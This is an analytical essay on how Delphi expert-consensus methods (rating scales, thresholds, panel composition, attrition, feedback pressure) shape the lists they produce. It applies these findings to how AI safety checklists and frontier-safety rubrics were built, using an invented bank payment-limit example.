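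On the three-point scale, patients rated each outcome as a main goal, a secondary goal or no goal. A main goal was one that the operation had to achieve to count as a success. The five-point scale had three levels of importance, "very important", "somewhat important" and "a little important", plus two answers for goals that the patient did not expect or that did not apply. On the nine-point scale, 7, 8 and 9 were labelled "important". A patient's rating counted towards consensus if it was "main goal", "very important", or 7 or higher.

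This table shows how many of the 19 goals passed in the first survey:

| Share of patients who had to agree | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| More than 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

At the 75% threshold, six goals passed on every scale and four failed on every scale. The other nine, almost half the list, passed on some scales and failed on others. Moving the threshold from 75% to 80% made no difference on the nine-point scale but removed five of the six goals on the five-point scale.

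Pain relief was one of the five. In the first survey, 69 of the 87 patients (79.3%) called it "very important", one short of the 80% threshold. A researcher who used that scale and threshold would have reported no consensus that a knee replacement should relieve pain. On the nine-point scale, 95.4% of the same patients rated pain relief important.

The patients' opinions may not have changed between scales. Someone who thinks a goal matters a lot, but less than some others, might choose "somewhat important" on one scale, which counts against consensus, and 7 on another, which counts towards it.

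Lange and colleagues used the second survey to measure how consistently patients answered when asked again (test-retest reliability). Patients changed 12% of their ratings on the three-point scale, 25% on the five-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. Most of the changes on the nine-point scale were small, such as from 8 to 9, so the 32% figure makes that scale look less reliable than it was. When the researchers grouped the nine points into three bands, only 9% of ratings changed band.

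The scales rank differently on weighted kappa, which penalises large changes in rating more than small ones. The nine-point scale scored 0.78, the three-point scale 0.63 and the five-point scale 0.47. When the nine points were grouped into bands, kappa fell to 0.58, partly because patients had put 88% of their ratings in the top band, which makes a lot of agreement likely by chance. Lange and colleagues concluded that reliability alone did not make any of the scales the best choice. They preferred the three-point scale for their own purpose because its "main goal" rating had a direct clinical meaning.

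Even slight inconsistency in people's answers can change a list. With a 75% threshold on the five-point scale, implant durability passed in the first survey and failed in the second, while climbing stairs and general health failed and then passed. The patients had received no feedback, so the group's opinion cannot have persuaded them. In a normal Delphi study, organisers could easily mistake some such changes for the effect of feedback.

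The experiment has limits as evidence about expert panels. The raters were patients with no training in the method, and they saw all three scales in the same questionnaire, so their answers on one could have influenced those on another. The scales differed in their labels as well as their lengths. Above all, Lange and colleagues compared ratings within surveys and did not run three complete Delphi studies, where feedback and discussion might have reduced or increased the differences between the scales.

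### Experiments with separate panels

Two randomised trials avoided the problem of people seeing every scale. De Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, divided 57 participants into two groups for the first round of a study on skin damage caused by incontinence. Both groups rated the same 58 outcomes. The group using a nine-point scale rated 24 as critical, and the group using a three-point scale rated 13.

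Remus and colleagues randomised 205 participants to use either a five-point or a nine-point scale for three rounds, with feedback. At the end, 24 outcomes had passed on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale. Lange and colleagues, in contrast, found that the five-point scale was the strictest.

The contradiction is mostly explained by which answers each team counted as a yes. On the five-point scale, Lange and colleagues counted only the top point, while Remus and colleagues counted the top two. Both teams counted 7, 8 and 9 on the nine-point scale. A five-point scale can therefore be strict or lenient depending on which ratings count, and a report that gives only the scale's length and the threshold omits essential information. Some participants in the Remus study also did not understand the middle option, labelled as being unsure whether the outcome was important, and Remus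 and colleagues suggest they may have chosen a higher rating to avoid it.

Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, held the ratings constant and changed only the rule for consensus. They took the final-round ratings from two completed Delphi studies, one on care for newborns and one on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which a baby's intestines lie outside the body. They then applied nine rules that other researchers had published. Five of the nine show the range:

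| Rule, on a scale from 1 to 9 | Gastroschisis outcomes kept (of 87) | Newborn care outcomes kept (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of participants score it above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| In each group, more than 70% score it 7–9 and fewer than 15% score it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| More than 75% of participants score it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| Each group's mean is above 7 | 26 | 24 |
| Each group's median is between 7 and 9 | 39 | 44 |

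Webbe and colleagues found that ranking outcomes by mean or by median gives much the same order. But the last two rows of the table show that the choice matters a great deal when researchers use the mean or median as a cut-off. Requiring a mean above 7 kept 24 of the newborn outcomes, while requiring a median of at least 7 kept 44. A few very low scores can pull down a mean without affecting the median.

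Consensus meetings had later reduced the two lists to 8 and 12 outcomes. None of the nine rules picked out exactly those outcomes, and a different rule came closest in each study. A match with the final list would not prove a rule right, however, because the people at the meetings had seen results that the original rules had already filtered.

### Rules that readers cannot reconstruct

If small changes in the rules can add or remove twenty items, readers need to know what the rules were and when the organisers chose them. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from many fields. In 86, the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but they had specified a threshold in advance in only 42. Among studies that defined consensus, the median threshold was 75%.

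Reporting was still poor in the more recent health studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed. Researchers reported defining consensus in advance in 36% of the studies and afterwards in 3%. The timing was unclear in the other 61%. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and the most common were 70%, 75% and 80%. In 12% of studies, readers could not tell which points on the scale counted as agreement. Reporting across the field is probably worse than these figures suggest, because the review excluded studies that did not define consensus at all.

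Researchers called their Delphi "modified" in 43% of the studies, which could mean that they began with a drafted list, held a meeting, fixed the number of rounds or ran the survey online. Some did not say what they had modified. Researchers in other studies made the same changes without using the label, so readers can infer very little from it.

An organiser who has already seen the votes can decide whether 79% is enough, and a reader of the published study often cannot tell whether that happened. None of this proves that researchers chose thresholds to get the lists they wanted, and a missing date may only be careless reporting.

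### An absent item on a safety checklist

Suppose eight of ten experts want a checklist for AI agents to include a payment limit. The item survives if the rule requires at least 80% support, but not if it requires more than 80%. Under the stricter rule, a bank that buys a certified agent sees only a checklist without a payment limit, and may reasonably assume the experts thought one unnecessary, even though most of them wanted it.

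Small panels also make the stated threshold misleading, because rounding up to a whole vote raises the share an item needs. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* used a 70% threshold with 11 to 16 participants per round. An item needed 12 of 16 votes in the first round, 8 of 11 in the second and 9 of 12 in the third, which is 73% to 75%. In a panel of ten, thresholds of 75% and 80% both require eight votes.

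Some rules also let a few experts veto an item. *Clinical Simulation in the Regulation of Software as a Medical Device* describes a study of how regulators could use simulation to assess medical software. The organisers dropped an item if fewer than 60% of the panel rated it important, a lenient threshold, or if more than 10% rated it unimportant. On a panel of 20, three experts could remove an item that the other 17 supported. This is a sensible way to produce a list that few people object to, but on an AI safety checklist it could remove a control against an attack that three experts had never come across.

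Most Delphi thresholds drop an item unless enough people support keeping it. This suits a core outcome set, which has to be short because every trial must measure everything on it. Trials can still measure other outcomes, so leaving out a moderately important one does little harm. A safety checklist also has to be manageable, but an attacker needs only one gap. For severe harms, the organisers could reasonably reverse the default and keep an item unless enough people agree to remove it.

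The rules matter most for items with moderate support. Few rules would remove an item that everyone considers critical, and in Remus and colleagues' trial, four of the five outcomes in the final set had passed on both scales. Moderate support can mean that an item is moderately important to everybody, or that it is vital to the few people who understand it. A hazard that only the two fraud specialists on a panel recognise may look unimportant in the totals. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that a cut-off doesn't show how strongly the minority feels.

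### What fixing the rules in advance can do

Organisers of Delphi studies can fairly reply to much of this criticism that any list needs a cut-off and that some items will always fall just below it. If they publish the scale, threshold and stopping rule before the first vote, they can't change these rules later to save a favourite item or drop an inconvenient one. Webbe and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own results, and Lange and colleagues also call for researchers to register their analysis plans in advance.

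Setting the rules in advance prevents that kind of manipulation, but it does not establish which rule is right. One honest team could have chosen the nine-point scale and a 75% threshold in advance and reported 15 goals for knee replacement, while another could have chosen the five-point scale and reported six. Readers of either study would have had no reason to suspect that the scale made so much difference.

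Sensitivity analysis helps with that problem. The organisers recalculate the results under other reasonable rules and report which items pass or fail each time. *Developing core indicators for identifying people at risk*, a study on late diagnosis of heart failure, describes two such checks. The researchers applied a looser definition of consensus to the first round and repeated the analysis with only the people who had completed all three rounds. For an AI checklist, this analysis would show a buyer whether the payment limit failed under every plausible threshold or only under the one the organisers chose.

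Anyone with the ratings can recalculate a list at a 70% or 80% threshold, but five-point ratings don't show what the same experts would have answered on a nine-point scale. To learn that, the organisers have to randomise the panel between scales, as Remus and colleagues did, or at least try out more than one scale beforehand. De Meyer and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that panels use the nine-point scale to prepare for discussion and the three-point scale for the final decision.

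Organisers can also publish the items that failed. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set a demanding threshold of 85% and reported statements that had not reached it by the last round as areas of disagreement. If the checklist's organisers did the same, the bank would see that eight of ten experts had wanted a payment limit. It could then ask the vendor for one, even if the certificate did not require it.

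## How do panel membership and group pressure shape the result?

A bank can't tell from "eight of ten experts wanted a payment limit" who the ten were, how many others had dropped out, or how many of the eight wanted the limit before they saw the other votes. A change in any of these can move an item across the consensus threshold, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI agents.

### Who gets a vote

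Suppose an item needs 70% support and the panel consists of two camps. Of the security specialists, 90% want a payment limit on the bank's agent. Of the people who build such agents, only 40% do. On a panel of 60 specialists and 40 builders, 54 + 16 = 70 people vote for the limit, and it stays. With 50 of each, 45 + 20 = 65 vote for it, and it goes. (The numbers are invented.)

Real groups can differ enough for this to happen. *Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey that asked 185 patients and 126 health professionals to rate 67 items for a core set on oesophageal cancer surgery. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) analyses what appears to be the same survey at greater length. In the first round, 22 of the 67 items had enough support in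 one group but not in the other, and only four items were in both groups' top ten. The groups split on 31 of 93 items in a similar survey on bowel cancer surgery, but on only 3 of 34 in one on breast reconstruction. Organisers can't know in advance how much their groups will disagree, so they need to count each group's ratings separately.

If the oesophageal survey had pooled its votes, patients would have cast about 60% of them, simply because more patients replied. Schifano and Niederberger warn that unequal numbers can bias results towards the largest group. In the bowel and breast surveys, the organisers carried an item into the second round if either group supported it. The same rule would keep the bank's payment limit whatever the panel's mix. But it would also let each group add items that suit it. Companies that sell security tests, for example, could vote for their own.

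People who are not invited to join a panel cannot vote on its result. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) describes how rheumatology specialists began meeting in 1992 to agree on what trials should measure, at first without patients. Ten years later, at a workshop on patients' perspectives, fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis, and the participants agreed to consider it for the core set of outcomes.

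Organisers also have a reason to keep a panel uniform. Mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones, according to Schifano and Niederberger, so a study that aims for consensus will look more successful if its panellists are similar.

### A disputed panel of 386

Panel stacking means filling a panel with people who already favour one position. One of the most detailed accusations of panel stacking concerns a paper that *Nature* published in 2022, *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*. Four co-chairs picked a core group of 40, mostly people they knew well, and the core group proposed further members. The full panel of 386 experts from 112 countries and territories agreed on 41 statements and 57 recommendations.

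*Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2024) checked the panellists' names against eleven open letters and campaign groups that it associated with "Zero-COVID", the policy of eliminating the virus. It found 14 of the 40 core members on these lists, and 73 of the 367 panellists who had allowed their names to be published. Only two of the 73 had disclosed the connection. The paper estimates that key members of such groups were probably less than 1% of all scientists who had published on Covid. That comparison probably overstates the imbalance, because the organisers wanted people engaged in pandemic policy, who are more likely to join campaigns than the average author of a Covid paper.

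The 73 known campaigners' votes made little difference to the count. Agreement with the statements averaged 96% in the final round. Even if all 73 had voted for a typical statement, about 95% of the other named panellists would also have supported it.

Kepp and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that members of a stacked core group can also choose the topics and word the questions before the vote. The words "lockdown", "loneliness" and "cost-benefit" never appear in the statements and recommendations, and no named panellist was among the most-cited researchers in any branch of economics or psychology. A panel of any size can't vote on a measure's drawbacks if nobody writes a question about them. An AI checklist could lose its payment limit in the same way if nobody in the core group had ever investigated fraud.

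The organisers do not seem to have published a reply, but a critic on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine argued that some of the supposedly extreme campaigns had asked for ordinary measures, such as good masks, ventilation and fairer access to vaccines. The critic also accused Kepp and colleagues of stacking their author list with opponents of strict Covid policies, and said that almost none of them had disclosed their advocacy. Five had disclosed that they signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement that favoured letting the virus spread among people at low risk.

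The politics of Kepp and colleagues are a good reason to check their count, but it comes from public lists and anyone can repeat it. The objection about ordinary measures is harder to answer, because the figure of 73 depends on who counts as an advocate. Kepp and colleagues showed that readers of the original paper could not have known about the connections, which would be a fault even if every recommendation was right. They did not show that any particular recommendation was wrong.

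### People who leave

Attrition, the loss of panellists between rounds, can create a consensus even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 13 of 20 experts (65%) support the payment limit, too few for it to pass. Three of the seven opponents then drop out. If the remaining 17 vote as before, the limit passes with 13 of 17 votes, or 76%.

Losses of this size are common. In the surveys that Brookes and colleagues studied, 11% to 26% of each group left between the two rounds. In a survey of obesity-surgery professionals by Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (*Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, 2026), 272 people answered the first round and 123 answered the second.

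Whether this biases the result depends on who leaves. Brookes and colleagues cite research by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, found no sign of this in a study on prostate cancer. The 13 people counted as dropouts had given an average score of 6.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.8 for those who stayed. However, these scores are averaged over 79 outcomes, so three opponents of one item could leave a panel and hardly change its average. This check would therefore miss the problem in the invented example.

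*Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey* (Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues, 2021) compared inviting everyone to every round with inviting only those who had answered the previous one, and found comparable final outcomes. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey* (Del Grande and Kaczorowski, 2023) adds that inviting everyone improved the response rate. Organisers therefore have little reason to exclude people who miss a round. The comparable outcomes also suggest that moderate attrition often does no visible harm, although this is less reassuring for a panel of 20, where three people have 15% of the votes.

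Attrition can change a panel's composition too. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) ran separate Delphi studies for five mental health professions. Among first-round participants, 86% of the psychiatrists but only 63% of the social workers remained in the third round. If the five groups had formed one panel, the social workers' share of the votes would have fallen from 7.3% to 5.7%.

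Organisers can check for this by recounting the earlier votes of the people who stayed. In the invented example, 13 of those 17 had supported the payment limit from the start, so the apparent rise from 65% to 76% came entirely from the departures.

### Pressure without a meeting

Panellists answer anonymously, but they see how the group voted, which can influence them. In the five studies by Barrios and colleagues, 628 professionals judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories was relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. They judged the categories again after seeing what percentage of the panel had said yes.

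Only 11% of the ratings changed. Support for a category usually grew in the next round if at least 75% of the panel had called it relevant, and usually shrank otherwise. Rough estimates from the published averages suggest that when at least 75% had said yes, people who had said no switched about 46% of the time, compared with about 4% for those who had said yes. When agreement was below 75%, people in the minority switched only about 26% of the time.

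Feedback can therefore magnify a small difference in who sits on the panel. With 80 security specialists and 20 builders, the bank's payment limit would start at 80% support and probably gain votes, but with 60 and 40 it would start at 70% and probably lose some. The turning point may not be 75% on other panels, because Barrios and colleagues asked their participants to keep the final list as short as possible, and some may have taken weak support as a hint to drop a category.

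These figures alone don't prove that people gave in to the group. Barrios and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the categories twice without feedback, and a "no" vote on a very popular category may sometimes be a mistake that the voter corrects on a second reading. The knee-replacement patients in Lange and colleagues' study also changed many ratings without feedback.

False feedback can help distinguish group pressure from second thoughts, because second thoughts would not systematically lead people towards an invented result. Around 1970 Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tried this in a Delphi study on the goals of a school of education. They told participants that the group had rated an item highly when it had actually rated it low, and participants then rated the item well above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) also gave panellists false feedback and saw their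 ratings move towards it.

Experts can have good reason to move towards the group's view. A builder who learns that 90% of security specialists want a payment limit has learned something useful, and Delphi's defenders would say that this is why panels have more than one round. But votes cast after feedback are no longer independent. If 15 of 20 experts support an item before seeing feedback and 19 support it afterwards, the four additional votes may reflect only the influence of the first 15.

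Panellists' explanations suggest that conformity is not the only reason they change their scores. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) collected 2,298 reasons for changed scores in three studies on cancer treatment. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%). The second was "vicarious thinking" (21%), or considering an outcome from somebody else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those answers mentioned other people's scores. But many participants gave no reason, and people who conform may not notice it or want to admit it. Schifano and Niederberger suggest that some experts may agree with the majority just to end the study.

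### Three trials of feedback

Brookes and colleagues tested real feedback in randomised trials within the three surgery surveys. In the second round, half the participants saw only their own group's first-round scores, while the other half saw the patients' and the professionals' scores separately.

The type of feedback made very little difference to how many items people rated differently, which was about half in most groups, or to how far their scores moved. But it did affect whether patients and professionals ended up supporting the same items:

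| Survey | Agreement between patients and professionals who saw only their own group's scores | Agreement between those who saw both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

The oesophageal figures are not strictly comparable, because some participants who saw only their own group's scores had a shorter questionnaire. In Macefield and colleagues' earlier report, the length of the lists varied with the scores participants saw. Professionals who saw both groups' scores rated 21 items as important, against 16 for those who saw only other professionals' scores. The corresponding figures for patients were 18 and 20.

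Bowel cancer patients who saw professionals' scores seemed to defer to them on one item but not on another. Patients had initially given passing blood an average importance of 7, while professionals had given it 5. Among patients who then saw the professionals' scores, 55% rated it essential, compared with 79% of those who did not. The professionals had rated lymph node harvest, the removal of lymph nodes during surgery, higher than the patients had, yet patients who saw this were less likely to rate it essential (56% against 74%). Chance probably explains some of these differences, because each half of the patient group had only about 40 people.

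Other trials have found smaller effects. MacLennan and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback in their prostate cancer study and found no meaningful difference. Patients and professionals had already agreed on 84% to 91% of the outcomes before any feedback, which left little room for improvement, and each feedback group had only about 15 professionals. Chalmers and colleagues showed half their panel the five top-rated items in each section. Support for those items rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points in that half and 2.3 in the other half. Support for many of the items was already nearly unanimous, so this was also a weak test of group pressure.

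Organisers could reduce the pressure by sending panellists arguments instead of percentages. Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment by Meijering and Tobi in which people who saw only arguments changed their answers as much as people who saw arguments and statistics, but agreed less with one another afterwards. For a safety checklist, hearing the reasons behind the votes may be worth having less agreement.

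Anonymity also ends if the organisers hold a final meeting. Kepp and colleagues cite a review of panels that write medical guidelines, in which chairs and co-chairs dominated the process and less influential members, such as patients, contributed less than 5% of the discussion.

### Shared training and interests

Experts who learned about AI safety from the same papers may all overlook payment fraud in the first round, before they have any feedback to follow.

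A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of a large panel. If r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, n experts provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, a panel of 20 and a panel of 100 are each worth about three independent experts. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the real value without knowing the right answers. But the formula shows why organisers should put more effort into finding different kinds of experts than into finding more of them.

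The usual ways of recruiting make it harder to assemble a panel with varied backgrounds. Organisers often go through professional associations or use snowball recruitment, in which members suggest people they know. Schifano and Niederberger report advice to avoid snowballing and to choose people deliberately for their different backgrounds.

Panellists' commercial interests can also affect the result. A builder may vote against a payment limit because it would make the product harder to sell, while a testing company may vote for every item that requires a test. Anonymity may make a self-interested vote easier to cast, because other panellists do not know whose it was, and it can prevent readers from taking the interest into account. Organisers can hide individual votes from the panel and still publish the members' names, their employers and the results for each group. A bank could then see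 whether only builders had opposed the limit.

Kepp and colleagues go further, saying organisers should avoid recruiting advocates and people with financial interests where possible. They acknowledge that this is difficult in fields where heavy industry involvement gives almost all the leading experts competing interests. AI has a similar difficulty, since developers' employees have much of the practical knowledge about the most advanced models. A panel without them might be more impartial but know less about how the systems fail. One compromise is to let these employees explain and comment on the items but not vote.

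### Would another panel choose the same list?

The simplest way to test a panel is to run a second one. Chalmers and colleagues unintentionally did something close to this when they split their participants by odd and even record numbers. Both halves received identical questionnaires in the first round. With the same 70% threshold, one half would have kept 58 of the 97 items and the other 53, and they disagreed on 11% of the items. The halves had not yet received different instructions, so chance differences between them are the obvious explanation.

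In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, people who saw different feedback disagreed on 3% to 22% of items. Judging by that 11%, much of this disagreement could have arisen even if everyone had seen the same scores.

In the second round of the obesity-surgery survey, the two halves disagreed on only 4% of items. But by then everyone had seen the whole panel's median scores, so the halves were no longer independent. Feedback can therefore make a list look more reproducible than it would be if the organisers started again with new people.

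Del Grande and Kaczorowski randomly divided 36 patients and clinicians into two panels. One panel rated 41 proposals for heart care, and the other ranked them. Both panels had the same top six, in a slightly different order, but the seventh item on each list was not among the 16 that the other panel considered in the final round. Because the panels used different methods, their disagreement can't be attributed to membership alone. Still, it fits the broader pattern that panels agree on the most popular items and differ on those near the cut-off.

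A random split also understates the problem, since both halves come from the same pool of people. In 1998 Paul Shekelle and colleagues published a stricter test, in which three separate panels judged when heart procedures and hysterectomies were appropriate. The panels agreed only moderately about which operations were unnecessary (kappa of about 0.5 for both types), but much better about which patients needed a heart procedure and had not received one (0.83). The members were all doctors working from the same medical literature, which is much larger and more settled than the literature on AI agents.

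### Are panels right?

Two panels can also agree on the wrong answer. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from forecasting and general knowledge. In a 1999 review of this evidence, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

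This is decent evidence that an anonymous panel is better than a committee meeting at answering factual questions. Like Dalkey's almanac experiments, it is weaker evidence about choosing checklist items. Whether a checklist should include a payment limit depends partly on how much money the limit would save, which is a factual question, and partly on how much loss a bank should tolerate, which is a judgement.

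Sackman's attack on Delphi at RAND drew replies in 1975 that are still relevant to certification. Peter Goldschmidt argued that Sackman had confused badly run studies with the method itself. This is a fair defence of Delphi, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't tell whether a particular study was run well. Joseph Coates replied that Sackman was wrong to judge Delphi as a scientific instrument, because it was meant to help people think about problems they had no better method for. On that view, a panel's vote is a reasonable way to draft a checklist but not evidence that the finished checklist measures safety.

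The arithmetic of composition and attrition applies unchanged to AI panels because it depends only on how people vote. The conformity findings probably apply too, although the effect could be much larger or smaller among AI specialists. The accuracy results transfer least well. According to Kepp and colleagues, consensus methods without a systematic review of the evidence are three to five times as likely to produce misleading advice as methods based on one. Researchers can estimate such a figure in medicine because they have other evidence to compare the advice with.

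The bank can gather such evidence about its agent by counting unauthorised payments and by hiring people to attack the agent with and without a payment limit. If the results contradict the panel's judgement, they should override it. But there is little agreed outcome data for the most serious risks from the most advanced models, so a panel could be wrong about them for years without anyone finding out.

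Organisers could recruit two panels through different networks, for example one through AI developers and one through security and fraud investigators, and keep them apart until both have voted. If people with opposing interests independently choose the same item, that supports it better than a unanimous vote among colleagues. Items that only one panel chooses would need a closer look, starting with why their supporters chose them.

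## How were AI checklists built, and what evidence do they offer?

Nobody seems to have tested an AI checklist by recruiting a second, separate panel. Most authors take items from earlier documents, decide which to keep, and sometimes ask experts to approve the result. The experts nearly always approve, so their approval is better evidence of what the field already believed than of what safety requires.

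### Who chose the items

The Canada Protocol is a checklist of ethical issues for people who use AI in mental health care and suicide prevention. To write it, Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019, *Canada Protocol*) extracted 450 possible problems from about a dozen reports and guides, then removed duplicates and unclear entries until 329 remained. The lead researcher cut another 285 because they did not concern AI or mental health, were too technical for clinicians, or applied only to the military. A supervisor revised the remaining 44 before a Delphi panel first saw the list, and the panel excluded six.

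One person therefore removed 87% of the 329 candidates, and the panel voted only on the rest. Many of the cuts were surely right, since a suicide-prevention app has no use for an item on military drones. But an item that is too technical for a clinician might be just what the app's developers need, and they are among the checklist's intended users. The paper does not list the 285 rejected items, so readers can't judge the cuts for themselves. It also gives the length of the first version as 43, 44 or 47 items in different places, and the final length as 38 or 40. (The printed checklist has 38.)

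Items are much easier to trace in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which proposes requirements for any method of auditing robustness. Robustness here means that a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Two researchers independently screened 2,890 publications, and the team kept 74, from which it drew 43 requirements. It published records that link each requirement to passages in the literature, so a critic can look up where an item came from. However, the search required words such as "developer" or "practitioner" together with "interview" or "survey", so it could have missed a purely technical paper about a new kind of attack.

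Expert surveys can start from an equally selective list. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts about 50 statements on what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, drawing on individual laboratories' current and planned practices, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues.

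The European Commission appointed the 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society who wrote ALTAI, the European self-assessment list. In 2019 the group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI with a draft list of questions. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot, and the group revised the questions before releasing the final list in 2020. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry had dominated the group and that only four of the 52 were ethicists. He also said the group had softened its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, into mere concerns. If he was right, the group had settled the hardest question about content, which uses to rule out, before the pilot began, and participants could only improve the remaining questions.

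SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, marked twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It derived the criteria from a single earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others (2025), and Campos is also an author of the assessment. The earlier paper adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have learned from decades of accidents, which is a good reason to borrow from them, but it doesn't show that the same practices will work for AI.

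Less is public about two other prominent lists. AIUC says a wide group of security specialists, researchers and lawyers developed AIUC-1, and it matches the requirements to older frameworks such as NIST's. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades companies on 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues. The institute's staff assemble the indicators and evidence, and outside reviewers give the grades. Neither organisation seems to have published experts' ratings of how relevant each item is. A list can still be useful without such ratings. A bank, for example, might find AIUC-1 far more useful than a list with a published Delphi study, because AIUC-1 was written for AI agents.

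### How one survey supported later lists

The 2023 survey shows how an early list can become evidence for later ones. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), two of whom had worked on the survey, cite it in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* to show that experts can agree on safety measures. Stelling and colleagues say that many of their criteria include practices that experts supported in the survey. Both lists include putting a senior executive in charge of risk. Survey respondents gave having a chief risk officer an average score of 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. In the SaferAI assessment, the median developer scored 0% for having such an officer.

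The rubric and the assessment partly rely on the survey. This is fine if readers count the three as one piece of evidence, but a reader who finds the same practice in all of them might mistake them for three independent endorsements.

Later work used the survey's method as well as its content. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) drew on the method in *Expert Survey*, which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety work. They invited 515 people and 53 responded, each rating only areas they knew. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from three people. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional, and checklist authors should not treat them as more than that.

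### Statements that are hard to reject

On average, 85.2% of respondents to the 2023 survey agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. A majority agreed with all but one of the 50 practices. Owotogbe and colleagues got a similar result from 128 respondents, with agreement in 81.2% of 5,504 ratings. Their least popular requirement had 72% support.

The agreement may mean that the items were good, or that few people would vote against them whatever they thought of the details. For example, two of the robustness requirements are that practitioners should receive practical guidance on choosing tests and that audits should use standard measures "where available". Schuett and colleagues suspect that their own abstract wording raised agreement, but they defend it as useful because a practice with broad support can be made specific later.

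Asking people whether they agree with general statements is a reasonable way to begin writing a standard, but they usually start to disagree when the wording becomes specific. In a 2023 survey, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. Three years later, the White House accord still did not define the auditors' qualifications or independence. The survey could not have settled either point because its statement about audits did not cover them.

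Respondents to the 2023 survey also worked quickly. They took a median of 11 minutes and rated about 45 statements each, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. That is enough time to decide whether an idea sounds sensible, but not to work out whether a laboratory could satisfy it on paper and still be dangerous.

The Canada Protocol's panel was much more critical, probably because it had a third option. Panellists could keep an item, exclude it or ask for a change, and an item needed 80% support to stay as it was. Only 12 items passed with their original or slightly changed wording, while 27 needed revision. In the robustness survey, similar objections appeared in the comments instead of the ratings, so the 81.2% figure does not reflect most of them. One respondent worried about overburdening low-risk systems, and another complained that the list mixed up auditing a system with engineering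 it. Of 586 usable comments, 394 led the researchers to refine a requirement, but no one rated the new wording.

Unanimous approval can be even less informative. In 2025 Ayomide Owoyemi and colleagues published a checklist for introducing AI in clinical settings, with questions drawn from 20 earlier studies. Thirty-five health professionals reviewed it in a modified Delphi study with an 80% agreement threshold. Revision reduced the checklist from 45 questions to 34, all of which reached 100% agreement in the final round. The researchers then added another question. An auditor with limited time can't tell from unanimous votes which questions are essential and which are merely harmless.

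### Who counted as an expert

The word "expert" covers very different people in these studies.

| Study | People invited | People who answered | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mörch and colleagues | 32 by name, plus two mailing lists | 16, then 8 | Specialists in technology and mental health or suicide prevention |
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | Mostly staff of AI laboratories, academics and people from civil society |
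| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | Researchers on AI reliability and security |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 1,720 | 143, of whom 128 counted | People with some AI experience, found on GitHub and LinkedIn |

In the robustness study, 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only a third said they had taken part in such an assessment or audit. More than half had tested systems for robustness, though, and a young engineer may know more about current models than a senior auditor. But some requirements concern matters such as an auditor's independence from the client, which people learn about by doing audits. Owotogbe and colleagues did not make the obvious check of whether experienced respondents gave different ratings.

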